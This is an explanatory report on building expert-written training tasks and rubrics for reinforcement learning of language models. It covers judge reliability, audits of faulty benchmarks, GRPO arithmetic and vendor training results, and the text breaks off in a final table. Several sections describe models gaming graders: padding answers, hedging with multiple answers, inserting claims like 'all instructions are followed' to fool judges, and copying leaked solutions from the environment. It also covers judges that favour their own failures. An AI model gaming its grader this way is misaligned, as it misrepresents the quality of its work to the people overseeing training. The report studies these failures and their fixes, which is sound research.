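Other studies use balanced accuracy or macro-F1. Balanced accuracy averages a judge's accuracy on criteria that were met and its accuracy on criteria that weren't. Macro-F1 also gives the two kinds equal weight but takes false alarms into account. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared three financial analysts with a panel of three models on 4,052 judgments about research reports. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judge models on 2,458 human-labelled criteria, some for research reports and some for long records of coding work.

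| Material | Experts or other people | Judge models |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Unanimous in 77.5% of cases | GPT-4.1: macro-F1 of 0.71 |
| PRBench | Kappa of 0.59 | GPT-4.1: kappa of 0.61 |
| ProfBench | Kappa of 0.91 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: macro-F1 of 0.79 |
| FinResearchBench II | Kappa of 0.62 | Panel of three: kappa of 0.69 |
| Peng and colleagues, research reports | Balanced accuracy of 94.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 94.7% |
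| Peng and colleagues, coding records | Balanced accuracy of 90.5% | GPT-5.4: 89.4% |

Judges match people in most rows, but in HealthBench and PRBench this is partly because the experts disagree so much with each other. On PRBench, professionals approved nearly all the criteria but often disagreed about whether an answer met them. ProfBench's experts agreed almost perfectly, and the judges fell short there. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a macro-F1 of 0.87 on physics but only 0.72 on finance, which suggests that judges may grade loan memos poorly. Peng and colleagues tested newer judges, but only after removing about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify.

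Much of the disagreement between physicians comes from the case being graded. Borgohain and Mariathas found that which physician was grading explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing the strictest or most lenient graders would hardly help. The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. So if two of the analyst's colleagues disagree about whether a loan memo is right, she should look first for information missing from the brief, such as whether to subtract cash from debt.

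If a judge is right 90% of the time on each of the loan memo's five required criteria, and its errors are random, the confident wrong memo will tie with or beat a complete one about 3% of the time. A memo that omits only its calculation will do so about 34% of the time. Such a judge is accurate enough to train a model to find the cap, but much worse for training the last refinements, where Zhang and colleagues say accuracy matters most.

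Real grading errors aren't random, either. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, so running it again would mostly repeat its mistakes. Surge used GPT-5 mini as its judge in training.

Judges sometimes pass a response for good behaviour that the criterion didn't ask about. In an example adapted from Peng and colleagues' data, a user asks a coding assistant to paste a secret key. The assistant refuses, but quotes its hidden instructions while explaining why. The criterion says it must not reveal those instructions, yet the judge passes it for refusing to share the key. A judge might similarly pass a loan memo on "shows the calculation" only because the ratio is right. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), reports that the order of the criteria and the labels used for scores can also sway judges.

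#### Judges that favour their own answers

Pombal and colleagues measured how much more often models used as judges wrongly pass their own failures than those of unrelated models. They had models judge whether code would pass a set of tests, then checked the verdicts against the real results. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it was 20 times as likely to pass failing code it had written itself as failing code from an unrelated model. On HealthBench, this bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. It was stronger for criteria that describe a fault, which rubrics use to deduct points, than for criteria that describe a merit.

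In training, all the attempts at a task come from one model, so a judge that adds the same amount to every score does no harm, because GRPO subtracts the average score. Leniency towards failures does do harm. A perfect memo can't score above full marks, so each wrong memo that the judge passes narrows the gap in scores that the model learns from. Using a judge from a different developer, as Surge did, is a sensible precaution, but a model can still learn what any judge rewards. Rezaei and colleagues cite experiments in which trained models earned ever higher marks from the judge used in training, while a panel of other judges did not prefer their answers.

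A panel of judges can help during training too. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a vote among five judges from different model families reduced the favouritism but didn't eliminate it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which would make such votes less useful over time.

Disagreement within a panel of model judges may be more useful to the rubric's author than the panel's vote. In *FinResearchBench II*, the three models split on 616 judgments, and the human analysts also split on 60% of those. The credit analyst could test her rubric on three cheap judges and start by rewriting the criteria on which they disagree.

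## Checking tasks before they are used

The credit analyst has a brief, a folder of files and a rubric. She has tested each of her criteria separately on a judge model, but someone else still has to check the whole task.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of grading errors, divides them into false positives, which reward a bad attempt, and false negatives, which reject a good one. The loan task produces a false positive if the judge passes a memo that states 4.2 without deriving it. It produces a false negative if the rubric requires the word "breach" but a correct memo says the company broke its limit.

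### From a second expert to a test run

The most informative check, though one of the slowest, is to give a second analyst the brief and the folder, but not the memo or the rubric, and have him do the work himself. If he also arrives at 4.2, the answer is probably right, though he may have made the same mistake as the first analyst. If he gets 3.9 because he subtracted cash, the brief is ambiguous, and if he can't finish, a file may be missing. The vendor can then run his memo through the grader to look for false negatives, since he wrote it without knowing the criteria. He needs about as long as the first analyst did, so a blind solution for every draft would double the price of the loan task to about $2,866. It makes sense to save this check for tasks that no attempt has passed, where it can help show whether a task is impossible or just very hard.

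It is cheaper to have another expert read the task, the reference answer and the rubric, with a senior colleague deciding any disputes. Readers are good at spotting an unclear brief but worse at spotting a wrong answer, because a fluent memo that reaches 3.82 looks fine to anyone who doesn't open the loan agreement. If both readers miss the clause, there is no dispute to send to the senior colleague. Three readers who each independently caught half of all faults would together miss only one in eight, but people tend to miss the same faults, so adding readers helps less than that.

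The vendor can also run the grader many times on one memo. If the verdict keeps changing, a criterion is probably vague or the software is unreliable. 硅星人 reports that in 2025 models often failed tests because the underlying system broke, and that running many attempts at once could crash it. So the vendor should run repeated tests at the load expected in training, checking that the reference answer always passes and an empty file always fails. Stable verdicts can still be wrong, since a judge model may repeat the same mistake on every run.

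Next, someone tries to get a high score without doing the work. For the loan memo, they might list every ratio from 3.5 to 4.5, or state that the memo has applied all contractual definitions correctly. The second trick can work, as *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes. Judge models gave high marks to answers that merely claimed to be correct, often until every answer to a question had full marks and the scores no longer distinguished between them. Requiring the judge to quote the lines that met each content criterion fixed this.

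The tester should also look for answers left in the environment. A model working on old code may find the fix in later versions of the project. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped one coding test after finding that some models copied solutions this way. In the loan task, the bank's final memo could have been left in a subfolder. A tester will think of perhaps a dozen tricks, but a model in training makes thousands of attempts. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust.

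Reviewers can search public data for copies of a task to see whether a model could have memorised the answer. Searching the web for distinctive sentences finds the obvious cases. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a more thorough method, which the company used on 500 bug-fixing tasks from public Python projects. GPT-5 received each task with its solution and tests, then had 15 turns to get another model to reveal details of the task. A judge model rated how much the other model revealed, and for the worst cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reproduced some solutions or task descriptions. But failing to extract anything doesn't prove that a model never saw the task.

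The last check is a small training run. The lab trains one copy of a model with the new batch and another without it, then compares them on tasks that neither has seen. This comes closest to measuring what the lab is paying for, but it does little to identify which tasks in the batch are faulty. The results can also be misleading. Z Finance reports that buyers often judge data by eye or on a very small model, and that one lab may find a batch useful while another finds it useless. A small model might learn nothing from loan tasks that a larger one would learn from.

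That matters because labs blacklist suppliers after such runs, according to both Chinese reports from November 2026. If a good batch looks useless by chance one time in ten, a lab that tests 20 good suppliers once each will ban about two of them. If the lab banned a supplier only after a second bad result, it would ban roughly one good supplier in a hundred, provided the errors are random and not caused by the small model.

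Some faults get through all of this and appear only when models start attempting the task:

| What the lab sees | It may be harmless if | Otherwise, look for |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt passes | The task is too hard for this model | A missing file, a wrong reference answer or a broken environment |
| Every attempt passes | The model has already mastered the work | A lenient grader, a leaked answer or a memorised task |
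| Scores rise but experts see no improvement | The experts are judging something the task wasn't meant to teach | Reward hacking |
| The grader rejects an expert's correct answer | The expert ignored an explicit instruction | A hidden requirement, or a criterion that allows only one wording |

### What audits have found

Labs rarely let outsiders inspect their training tasks, so the best evidence on error rates comes from public tests. OpenAI created one such test, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

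In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those tasks, which its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% had material faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the sample, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to add a feature to a program that draws diagrams of code, but its tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The description of one mathematics task covered one bug, while its tests covered three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

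The 59.4% applies to the 138 tasks that a strong model had trouble with. That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full 500, though the other 362 may contain faults too. OpenAI benefits when faults in a test explain its models' failures, but it published examples that any programmer can check.

Faulty tasks collect among the hard ones because some are broken in ways that no attempt can pass. Suppose a batch of 100 tasks contains 10 like this. If the model solves 72 of the 90 sound tasks, 28 tasks remain unsolved, and 36% of them are broken. Once it solves 86, only 14 remain, and 71% of them are broken. A lab that discards the tasks its model can already solve therefore raises the share of broken tasks in its batch.

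Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, started with this kind of selection. Its organisers, at the Center for AI Safety and the vendor Scale AI, kept questions that leading models had failed and gave each question between one and three reviews (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Zhai, Wang and colleagues later rechecked the whole set for Alibaba (*HLE-Verified*, 2026). Experts examined each question and answer, and several models tried each question eight times. Two separate teams then proposed repairs to faulty questions, and Alibaba's own experts chose between the proposals or combined them.

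Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The team repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not all of these remaining questions had incorrect answers, because the faults also include poor notation and flawed explanations, and the team passed a question only if it saw no serious risk of ambiguity. But many of the errors had caused good answers to be marked as failures. On questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, eight models scored 30 to 40 points higher after the repairs.

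Mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a set of problems that typically take a specialist hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. By June, Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

A random sample represents a whole set of tasks better than a sample of failures. *SALUS* (2026) sampled 200 of the 1,534 development tasks in BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries, and found that 68 were wrong. BIRD's owners then did their own manual review and left 47 of the 68 unchanged.

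| Test | Tasks examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, chosen because o3 often failed | 59.4% materially faulty |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 screened by software, 286 then reviewed | 27.4% broken according to AI agents and a researcher, 34.1% according to engineers |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 26.7% passed, 45.7% repaired, 27.6% uncertain |
| FrontierMath | 350 | 42% corrected or removed |
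| BIRD | 200 chosen at random from 1,534 | 34% wrong |

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew that advice after the audit in the table, which its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own opinions before reading the software's analysis, which helps keep a confident report from swaying them. Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on this test, so if 27.4% of its tasks are broken, models must have passed some of the broken ones. One explanation is loose tests, which accept incomplete work. The engineers named these as the main problem in 9.4% of the set, while the AI agents did so in only 4.1%.

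Training tasks are probably at least as error-prone as these tests, since labs pay less for each one and, according to Niederman and colleagues, tolerate more noise in them than in evaluations. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro took their tasks from existing software projects, so the figures for Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath are a better guide to what experts produce when they write hard questions from scratch.

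### What these errors would do in training

Random errors do less harm than the audits might suggest. Call the false-positive rate ρ⁺ and the false-negative rate ρ⁻. A good attempt passes with probability 1 − ρ⁻ and a bad one with probability ρ⁺, so the average advantage of doing the work properly is

$$(1-\rho^-) - \rho^+ = 1 - \rho^- - \rho^+$$

If a grader fails 5% of good attempts and passes 5% of bad ones, good attempts keep 90% of their advantage in average score. If both error rates are 30%, they keep 40%, and the model learns more slowly but still in the right direction. At 50%, the grades are random and the advantage disappears.

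*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested this on programming tasks by adding random errors to the grader. The model's best average score on the programs' tests was 0.892 with 5% errors in each direction, 0.869 with 30% and 0.781 with 50%. At 50% the grades are random, so that score probably reflects mostly what the model could do before training. Nearly all the settings were run only once, and some noisier graders led to slightly higher scores than the cleanest one, so small differences mean little.

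A wrong reference answer does more damage because it is wrong every time. Suppose the analyst overlooks the cap and records 3.82 as correct. Twelve of the model's sixteen attempts now pass, and the four that found the cap fail. Under GRPO, the multiplier is 0.58 for each wrong memo and −1.73 for each right one, so training most strongly discourages the skill the lab wanted to teach.

An overly strict test can do something similar. If four of sixteen attempts fix a bug but only one uses the function name in the tests, that one gets a multiplier of 3.87. The other three fixes get −0.26, the same as the attempts that fixed nothing. If none uses the name, all sixteen fail and the lab only wastes its computing. A 30% error rate could therefore mean a somewhat smaller batch or a model that has learned bad habits, depending on the kind of error.

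### Pasted answers and padded orders

Some contractors deliberately submit text written by an LLM as their own. A researcher at a younger lab asked Barber and Denain, "how do you make sure they're not just using LLMs?" Vendors monitor contractors' screens, but the retail expert in Dzieza's article avoided this by turning off the monitoring software. It isn't publicly known how often vendors miss pasted text or falsely accuse contractors who wrote their own work.

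False accusations could be common even with a good detector. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain pasted text, and a detector catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 80 drafts with pasted text and 45 without. More than a third of the accusations would be false, and a contractor who loses her place on a platform may have no way to contest the decision.

Checking the work itself seems fairer than guessing whether a contractor used a chatbot. If a contractor has a chatbot write the loan memo, the reference answer will probably be 3.82, the model's usual wrong answer. The task's pass rate is then 75%, so the task looks sound and fairly easy. A second analyst who solved it without seeing the reference answer would expose the error, unless that analyst also used a chatbot.

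Suppliers can also pad whole orders. Z Finance, citing 硅星人, says that a Beijing lab ordered 100,000 legal, medical and programming questions with answers for five million yuan, or 50 yuan (about $7) each. The main contractor passed the work on at 30 yuan per question, a second company passed it on at 12 to 15, and university students finally did it. Only the first 5% was done carefully. The supplier filled the rest using scripts, because buyers usually inspect only 3% to 5% of a delivery.

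Checking three random items would almost certainly have exposed the padding, because the chance that all three came from the polished part was 1 in 8,000. Lighter padding is harder to catch. If a tenth of an order is filler, a random sample of 20 items will contain none of it about 12% of the time. Random sampling also doesn't help much when the filler is good. Z Finance describes suppliers that generate reasoning with a leading model, tidy the format and sell it as advanced data. A buyer may find nothing wrong with any item and still have paid expert prices for text it could have generated itself.

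### When a model games the rubric

A task can pass every check and still go wrong in training, because the model can learn easier ways to score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this with medical questions. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics, scoring each answer by the total weight of the criteria it met. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, for whether an answer gets the main decision right for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

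After training, the model wrote answers four times as long. It answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text. Cutting the answers by 42% didn't restore the score, so length was more a symptom than the cause. The problem was that a reminder to drink fluids could score as many points as a correct decision about whether the patient needed urgent care, and was much easier to write.

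To repair this, the researchers sorted each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all its criteria. They also gave each group a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancelled the group's credit. With these changes, the score on the physicians' criteria was 36.8 instead of 26.0, and the score on the detailed rubrics rose to 35.0. The repair was only partial, because the untrained model had scored 54.1 on the physicians' criteria with cautious answers that left out much of what the detailed rubrics required. Another model did the scoring, so it would be useful to know whether doctors agree with the scores.

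For the loan memo, the analyst could put the clause, the earnings, the ratio and the conclusion in one group and the calculation in another. The confident wrong memo, which cites the clause and shows its calculation, would drop from 0.4 to 0.2 even without a penalty. However, a memo that was otherwise correct but did not cite the clause would also score 0.2. Grouping removes partial credit, which a weak model may need to start learning.

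The researchers could also see the weakness before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how many points each edit added or removed.

| Edit | Criteria scored separately | Grouped, with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |
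| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | about +1 | about +1 |

The analyst could try the same thing in an hour. If mentioning interest-rate risk raises a memo's score more than deleting its conclusion lowers it, she should change the rubric before the lab trains on it.

A better judge solves only part of the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI study, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with a weak judge and a strong one. They then asked three leading models to check the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met. With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, all three models rejected 39% of these new passes on medical questions early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Common errors included passing a criterion that was only partly met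 and counting something the answer implied but did not state.

Even with the strong judge, the leading models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and little of it penalised errors or padding. Software generated the training rubrics both in this study and in the medical experiment with the grouped criteria, so experts might write better ones. But HealthBench's physicians also put most of their weight, 76%, on things to include.

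During training, a rising rubric score is weak evidence of progress. Bansal and colleagues call the rise guaranteed, and they had two outside judges mark answers without seeing the rubric. Every 20 steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades each answer with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another developer. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount doesn't widen the gap between the two scores, so a widening gap suggests that the model is learning to score well with the training judge without writing better answers. The stronger judge can also overrate answers, so it is worth having a credit analyst read a few of the memos.

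## Training on the tasks and measuring the gain

Most published experiments with expert-written tasks use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), where "policy" means the model being trained. Earlier algorithms compared each attempt's score with a prediction from a second model. GRPO instead compares it with the average score for a group of attempts at the same task, which saves a lot of memory because it doesn't need the second model.

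### One step of GRPO

Suppose the model attempts the loan memo eight times, and the grader gives 1 for a complete memo and 0 for anything else. If one memo succeeds, the average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is 0.331. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives a multiplier of +2.65 for the successful memo and −0.38 for each failure.

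If a share *p* of the attempts succeeds, the multipliers are

$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The rarer result always gets the stronger push. With seven successes in eight, each success gets only +0.38 and the lone failure gets −2.65.

To limit how much one training step could change the model, Bansal and colleagues stopped raising a word's probability once it had risen by 28%, and stopped lowering it once it had fallen by 20%. They also penalised the model for drifting from a frozen copy of the original, which makes it harder to win points with strange text.

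Long attempts can distort training by outweighing short ones. In *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), a guide by the vendor Mercor and the developers of the SkyRL training program, attempts at office tasks ranged from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. If every token counts equally, the longest attempt has 64 times the influence of the shortest. Giving each task equal weight instead raised a model's score by 3.9 points.

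### How often the model should succeed

The model learns from a pass-or-fail task only when a group contains both successes and failures. The table shows how often that happens.

| Model's pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 3% | 22% | 39% | 86% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | almost 100% |
| 70% | 94% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
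| 95% | 34% | 56% | 96% |

Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The two rules are roughly consistent, because the chance of at least one success is 73% in 64 attempts at a 2% pass rate and 72% in 128 attempts at 1%. At lower pass rates, the lab pays for many groups of attempts that are useless because every attempt fails. At Mechanize's estimate of $480 for 64 attempts, each useful group costs about $660 at a pass rate of 2% and $1,010 at 1%.

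Sixty-four attempts give only a rough measure of such a low pass rate, though. A task with a true pass rate of 2% has a 27% chance of producing no successes, so a lab that drops every task with no successes loses more than a quarter of the tasks at that rate that it wanted to keep. Running another 64 attempts on the tasks with no successes would cut the loss to about 8%.

Very hard tasks also need a more accurate grader. Suppose the model succeeds 2% of the time and the grader wrongly passes 5% of failures. In 64 attempts, the grader would pass about 1.3 real successes and 3.1 failures, so training would mostly reinforce failed attempts. If the model succeeded 30% of the time, the same grader would pass about 19 real successes and 2 failures.

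The upper limit has a different explanation, because the table shows that a 70% task still produces a mixed group nearly every time. The model could go on learning from such a task, but a harder one may be a better use of the same computing. Only one person gave Barber and Denain the figure of 70% for dropping a task, and *Mint-Agent* (2026), which describes a model for financial work, sets the limit at 80%. Its training program also sets aside any group whose scores are all the same, and draws extra tasks until the batch is full.

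A researcher at a younger lab also wanted tasks to share skills, which makes sense for tasks that the model never passes at first. The model can learn to handle a loan agreement with three nested definitions of earnings if it has already practised on agreements with one, but practice at drafting wills probably wouldn't help.

### What partial credit changes

With a rubric, failed memos can still get different scores. Suppose none of the eight memos gets the right ratio. Seven show their calculation but meet no other criterion, so each scores 0.2. The eighth also cites the clause that defines earnings, without applying it, and scores 0.4. A pass-or-fail grader would give all eight zero. With the rubric, the eighth gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each.

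These are the same multipliers that a fully correct memo and seven failures got earlier. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size, so a small improvement can be reinforced as strongly as a fully correct memo. That is useful here, because a model that opens the agreement is closer to finding the cap, but it would be harmful if the extra 0.2 came from a criterion about headings. One later version of GRPO leaves out the division, which would give the eighth memo +0.175, compared with +0.875 for a fully correct memo among seven that score zero.

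Bansal and colleagues' experiment shows that differences in score have to reflect differences in quality. They trained a small model to rewrite search queries, changing only the reward between runs. Without rewriting, the search found the right document among its first three results for 71.9% of questions. Training with a pass-or-fail reward lowered this to 68.0%. A more finely graded automatic reward produced different scores in 41% of groups but only brought the result back to 71.9%. Adding the rubric based on experts' marks raised it to 74.0%.

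Partial credit can also work less well than all-or-nothing rewards. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), He, Li and colleagues at Meta trained the company's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. The model scored 58.1% when an answer earned a reward only for meeting every criterion, and 53.6% when the reward was the share of criteria met. The test counts only complete successes, so it favours the first method. Even so, partial credit scored higher in one of the three categories, by 64.4% to 56.4%. The paper reports 55.7% for an equal mix of the two rewards, but the three category scores for that mix average 52.8%.

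The model's performance before training probably matters more than these differences. Maverick already met every criterion on 51.4% of the test tasks before training, so complete successes were probably common in training too. A model that passes 1% of loan tasks would usually receive no reward if the reward required meeting every criterion.

### Results from companies that sell the tasks

Surge AI has published two experiments. In the smaller one, Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on about 900 ComplexConstraints tasks, mostly business writing and scheduling. On tasks held out for testing, the share of criteria the model met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, close to the score of a model about 60 times its size that had not had this training.

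Meeting most criteria is much easier than completing a task. If the model had an independent 73.4% chance of meeting each of a typical task's 19 criteria, it would meet all of them about once in 350 attempts. The real rate is higher because criteria tend to be met or missed together, but most attempts would still fall short for someone who needs every requirement met.

The model's score also rose from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge, a test made up of longer conversations. The training tasks were all single requests, yet the largest gain, from 23.6% to 45.7%, was in remembering instructions from earlier in a conversation. Mehta and colleagues suspect that keeping track of 19 requirements takes the same skill whether they arrive together or one at a time.

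AdvancedIF is only partly an outside test. Mehta and colleagues describe it as independently designed, with different rubric authors, but He and colleagues name Surge as the vendor that supplied its experts. The same company therefore recruited the writers of both sets, even if they were different people. Mehta and colleagues also trained the model only once and advise readers to trust the rough size of the gains more than the exact figures.

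*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes Surge's larger experiment, set in a simulated online shop for computer parts. The shop has more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and policies, and 23 tools for using them. The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion weights, once through 1,000 customer-support tasks, with 16 attempts at each. The training reward was the share of a task's criteria that the model met, but passing a test task required meeting all of them. On 150 other tasks from the same shop, the model's pass rate rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

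Since the test tasks share the training tasks' shop, part of that gain could come from learning its tools and records. Three outside tests are more informative:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL Parallel (several software commands at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service in another shop) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon (108 long tasks in 32 programs) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

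The researchers ran Toolathlon three times with each model. The number of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19, so the trained model was more consistent as well as better on average. Mehta and colleagues attribute the gain to the realism of the shop and the experts' rubrics, but they left it to future work to test this by training on simpler or machine-made versions of the same tasks.

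Scale AI's medical and scientific experiments used expert material less directly. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 scientific ones, using rubrics written by a model. Compared with training on a judge's overall marks without a rubric, their best method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and on HealthBench. Scale's later study of reward hacking found that stronger models rejected many of the passes this judge gave, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini marks highly. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more reliable, though smaller.

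Zhang and colleagues, from Scale and two universities, separated the training judge from the test more cleanly in a finance experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 1,147 finance questions with rubrics by GPT-4.1, then tested it on PRBench, which has rubrics by finance professionals. Experts wrote none of the training material. The model's score rose from 17.4% to 26.9% with first-draft rubrics and to 30.2% with revised ones. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers gave 22.2%.

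#### Mercor's law, banking and consulting tasks

Mercor has published the most on training with tasks from these professions. It measured the results on its own test, APEX-Agents. Each task in the test has about four criteria, according to Vidgen and colleagues, and a model must meet all of them.

*Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reports the first experiment. Applied Compute, a company that trains models for businesses, trained GLM 4.6 on 874 tasks from 50 simulated firms, none of which appears in the test. After training, the model's pass rate nearly doubled from 3.8%, or about 18 of 480 tasks.

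In one example, a lawyer has to check whether a company's payments to shareholders comply with US tax law. The untrained model found the right records but assumed that the payments matched the ownership stakes, and wrote a professional-looking memo saying that the company broadly complied. The trained model read the tax code, recalculated the payments and found that one shareholder had received too much in two different years. The untrained model's assumption closely resembles the mistake of accepting management's earnings in the loan memo. A bank would pay for this kind of improvement, though this is a single example that Mercor chose.

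The second experiment, reported in *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026), used a newer model, GLM-4.7, and almost 2,000 tasks. On Mercor's ranking by average score, the untrained model placed 17th and the trained version 4th. According to a footnote, the two versions used different software for running the tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Mercor thinks the untrained model's software often gives better results, in which case the comparison may understate the gain. The trained model also used about four times as many tokens per attempt, so a customer would pay for some of the improvement every time the model ran.

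Robinson (2026), in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, tested the same model on other benchmarks. Its score rose from 26.5% to 34.6% on Toolathlon and from 52.5% to 58.2% on APEX, an earlier Mercor test in which the model gets the exact files it needs. The APEX gains were concentrated in medicine and law, although the training tasks included no medicine. The score in finance, which the training tasks did include, fell slightly, within the margin of error. Robinson attributes the medical gain to better habits, such as keeping important details in the final answer.

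The third experiment, in September 2026, is the best documented. Mercor trained Qwen3.5, with 397 billion weights, on 1,928 tasks and raised its pass rate from 16.1% to 27.3%. Most of the improvement remained with different agent software, and the model also did better on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work.

Mercor also reported how much the set-up matters. Before training a smaller model, the team repaired faults such as missing software and a slide-making tool that returned nothing even when it had worked. The repairs raised the model's average score from 22.7% to 28.7%, about as much as a full pass through the training tasks would have added without the repairs. The team then trained the model on just 32 tasks to see whether it could learn them at all. It did poorly on tasks that required a finished file, which the team traced to how the grader compared files.

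A week later, *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) described a more serious problem with the test. In July, Mercor had discovered that models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer. A loan memo could say that the ratio was "3.82 on management's figures, or 4.2 if the cap applies" and still pass a criterion for which 4.2 was the only correct answer. The revised test scores such hedging as zero, and some older models lost more than 20% of their passes.

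All three training results come from the original test, and Mercor says the September training tasks have the same form. Training could therefore have taught the models to hedge. After the second experiment, final answers had roughly tripled in length, from 631 to 1,956 tokens. Foody and colleagues considered this a moderate increase and pointed out that the untrained model often just reported that it couldn't find the files. Rescoring the trained models on the revised test would show how much of the gain remains.

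These experiments also start from fairly weak models. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68.6%, far above 27.3%, though on a revised test that isn't directly comparable with the original. A model that strong would already pass many of the tasks Qwen3.5 learned from, so its developer would have to discard those and pay experts to write harder ones.

### Results from buyers and users

Meta has described three kinds of expert work that it bought from Surge for its AdvancedIF project. The experts wrote the instructions that the model practised on. They also wrote several thousand rubrics for other instructions, which Meta used to train a model to write the rubrics for the practice set. Lastly, they marked answers criterion by criterion and explained their verdicts. Meta trained the judge on these marks and explanations, and the judge's agreement with human experts rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on a scale from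 0 to 1.

With this system, Maverick improved from 51.4% to 58.1% on AdvancedIF and from 37.4% to 40.3% on MultiChallenge, but only from 89.9% to 90.0% on IFEval. Early in training, it learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which fooled the judge. Meta says it solved the problem by adding two criteria to every rubric, one against such remarks and one against answers that stopped mid-sentence.

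Meta has less reason than Surge to exaggerate the value of training data, because it doesn't sell any. But Surge supplied both the training instructions and the main test, so the smaller gain on MultiChallenge may be a better estimate of the general improvement.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes some of the reinforcement learning data NVIDIA used for its own models. The data includes 2,847 programming problems from past competitions, each with a program to check solutions. People wrote those problems for contestants rather than for NVIDIA. NVIDIA also built a finance environment in which the model searches company filings, gathers evidence and submits an answer with sources. It designed this environment to develop the skills measured by one finance test, so a higher score on that test would be weaker evidence of improvement in financial work generally.

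Vanguard's experiment is the most independent of those discussed here, since the company uses such models for its own work and doesn't sell data. However, it covered only search queries on general questions. The average score from the two outside judges, which were not given the rubric, rose only from 0.743 to 0.755, but both judges rated the rubric-trained versions better in every comparison.

### Repeat runs, equal budgets and blind judges

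The experiments differ in who ran them, who wrote the test and what the trained model had to beat.

| Experiment | Run by | Main test written by | Compared with |
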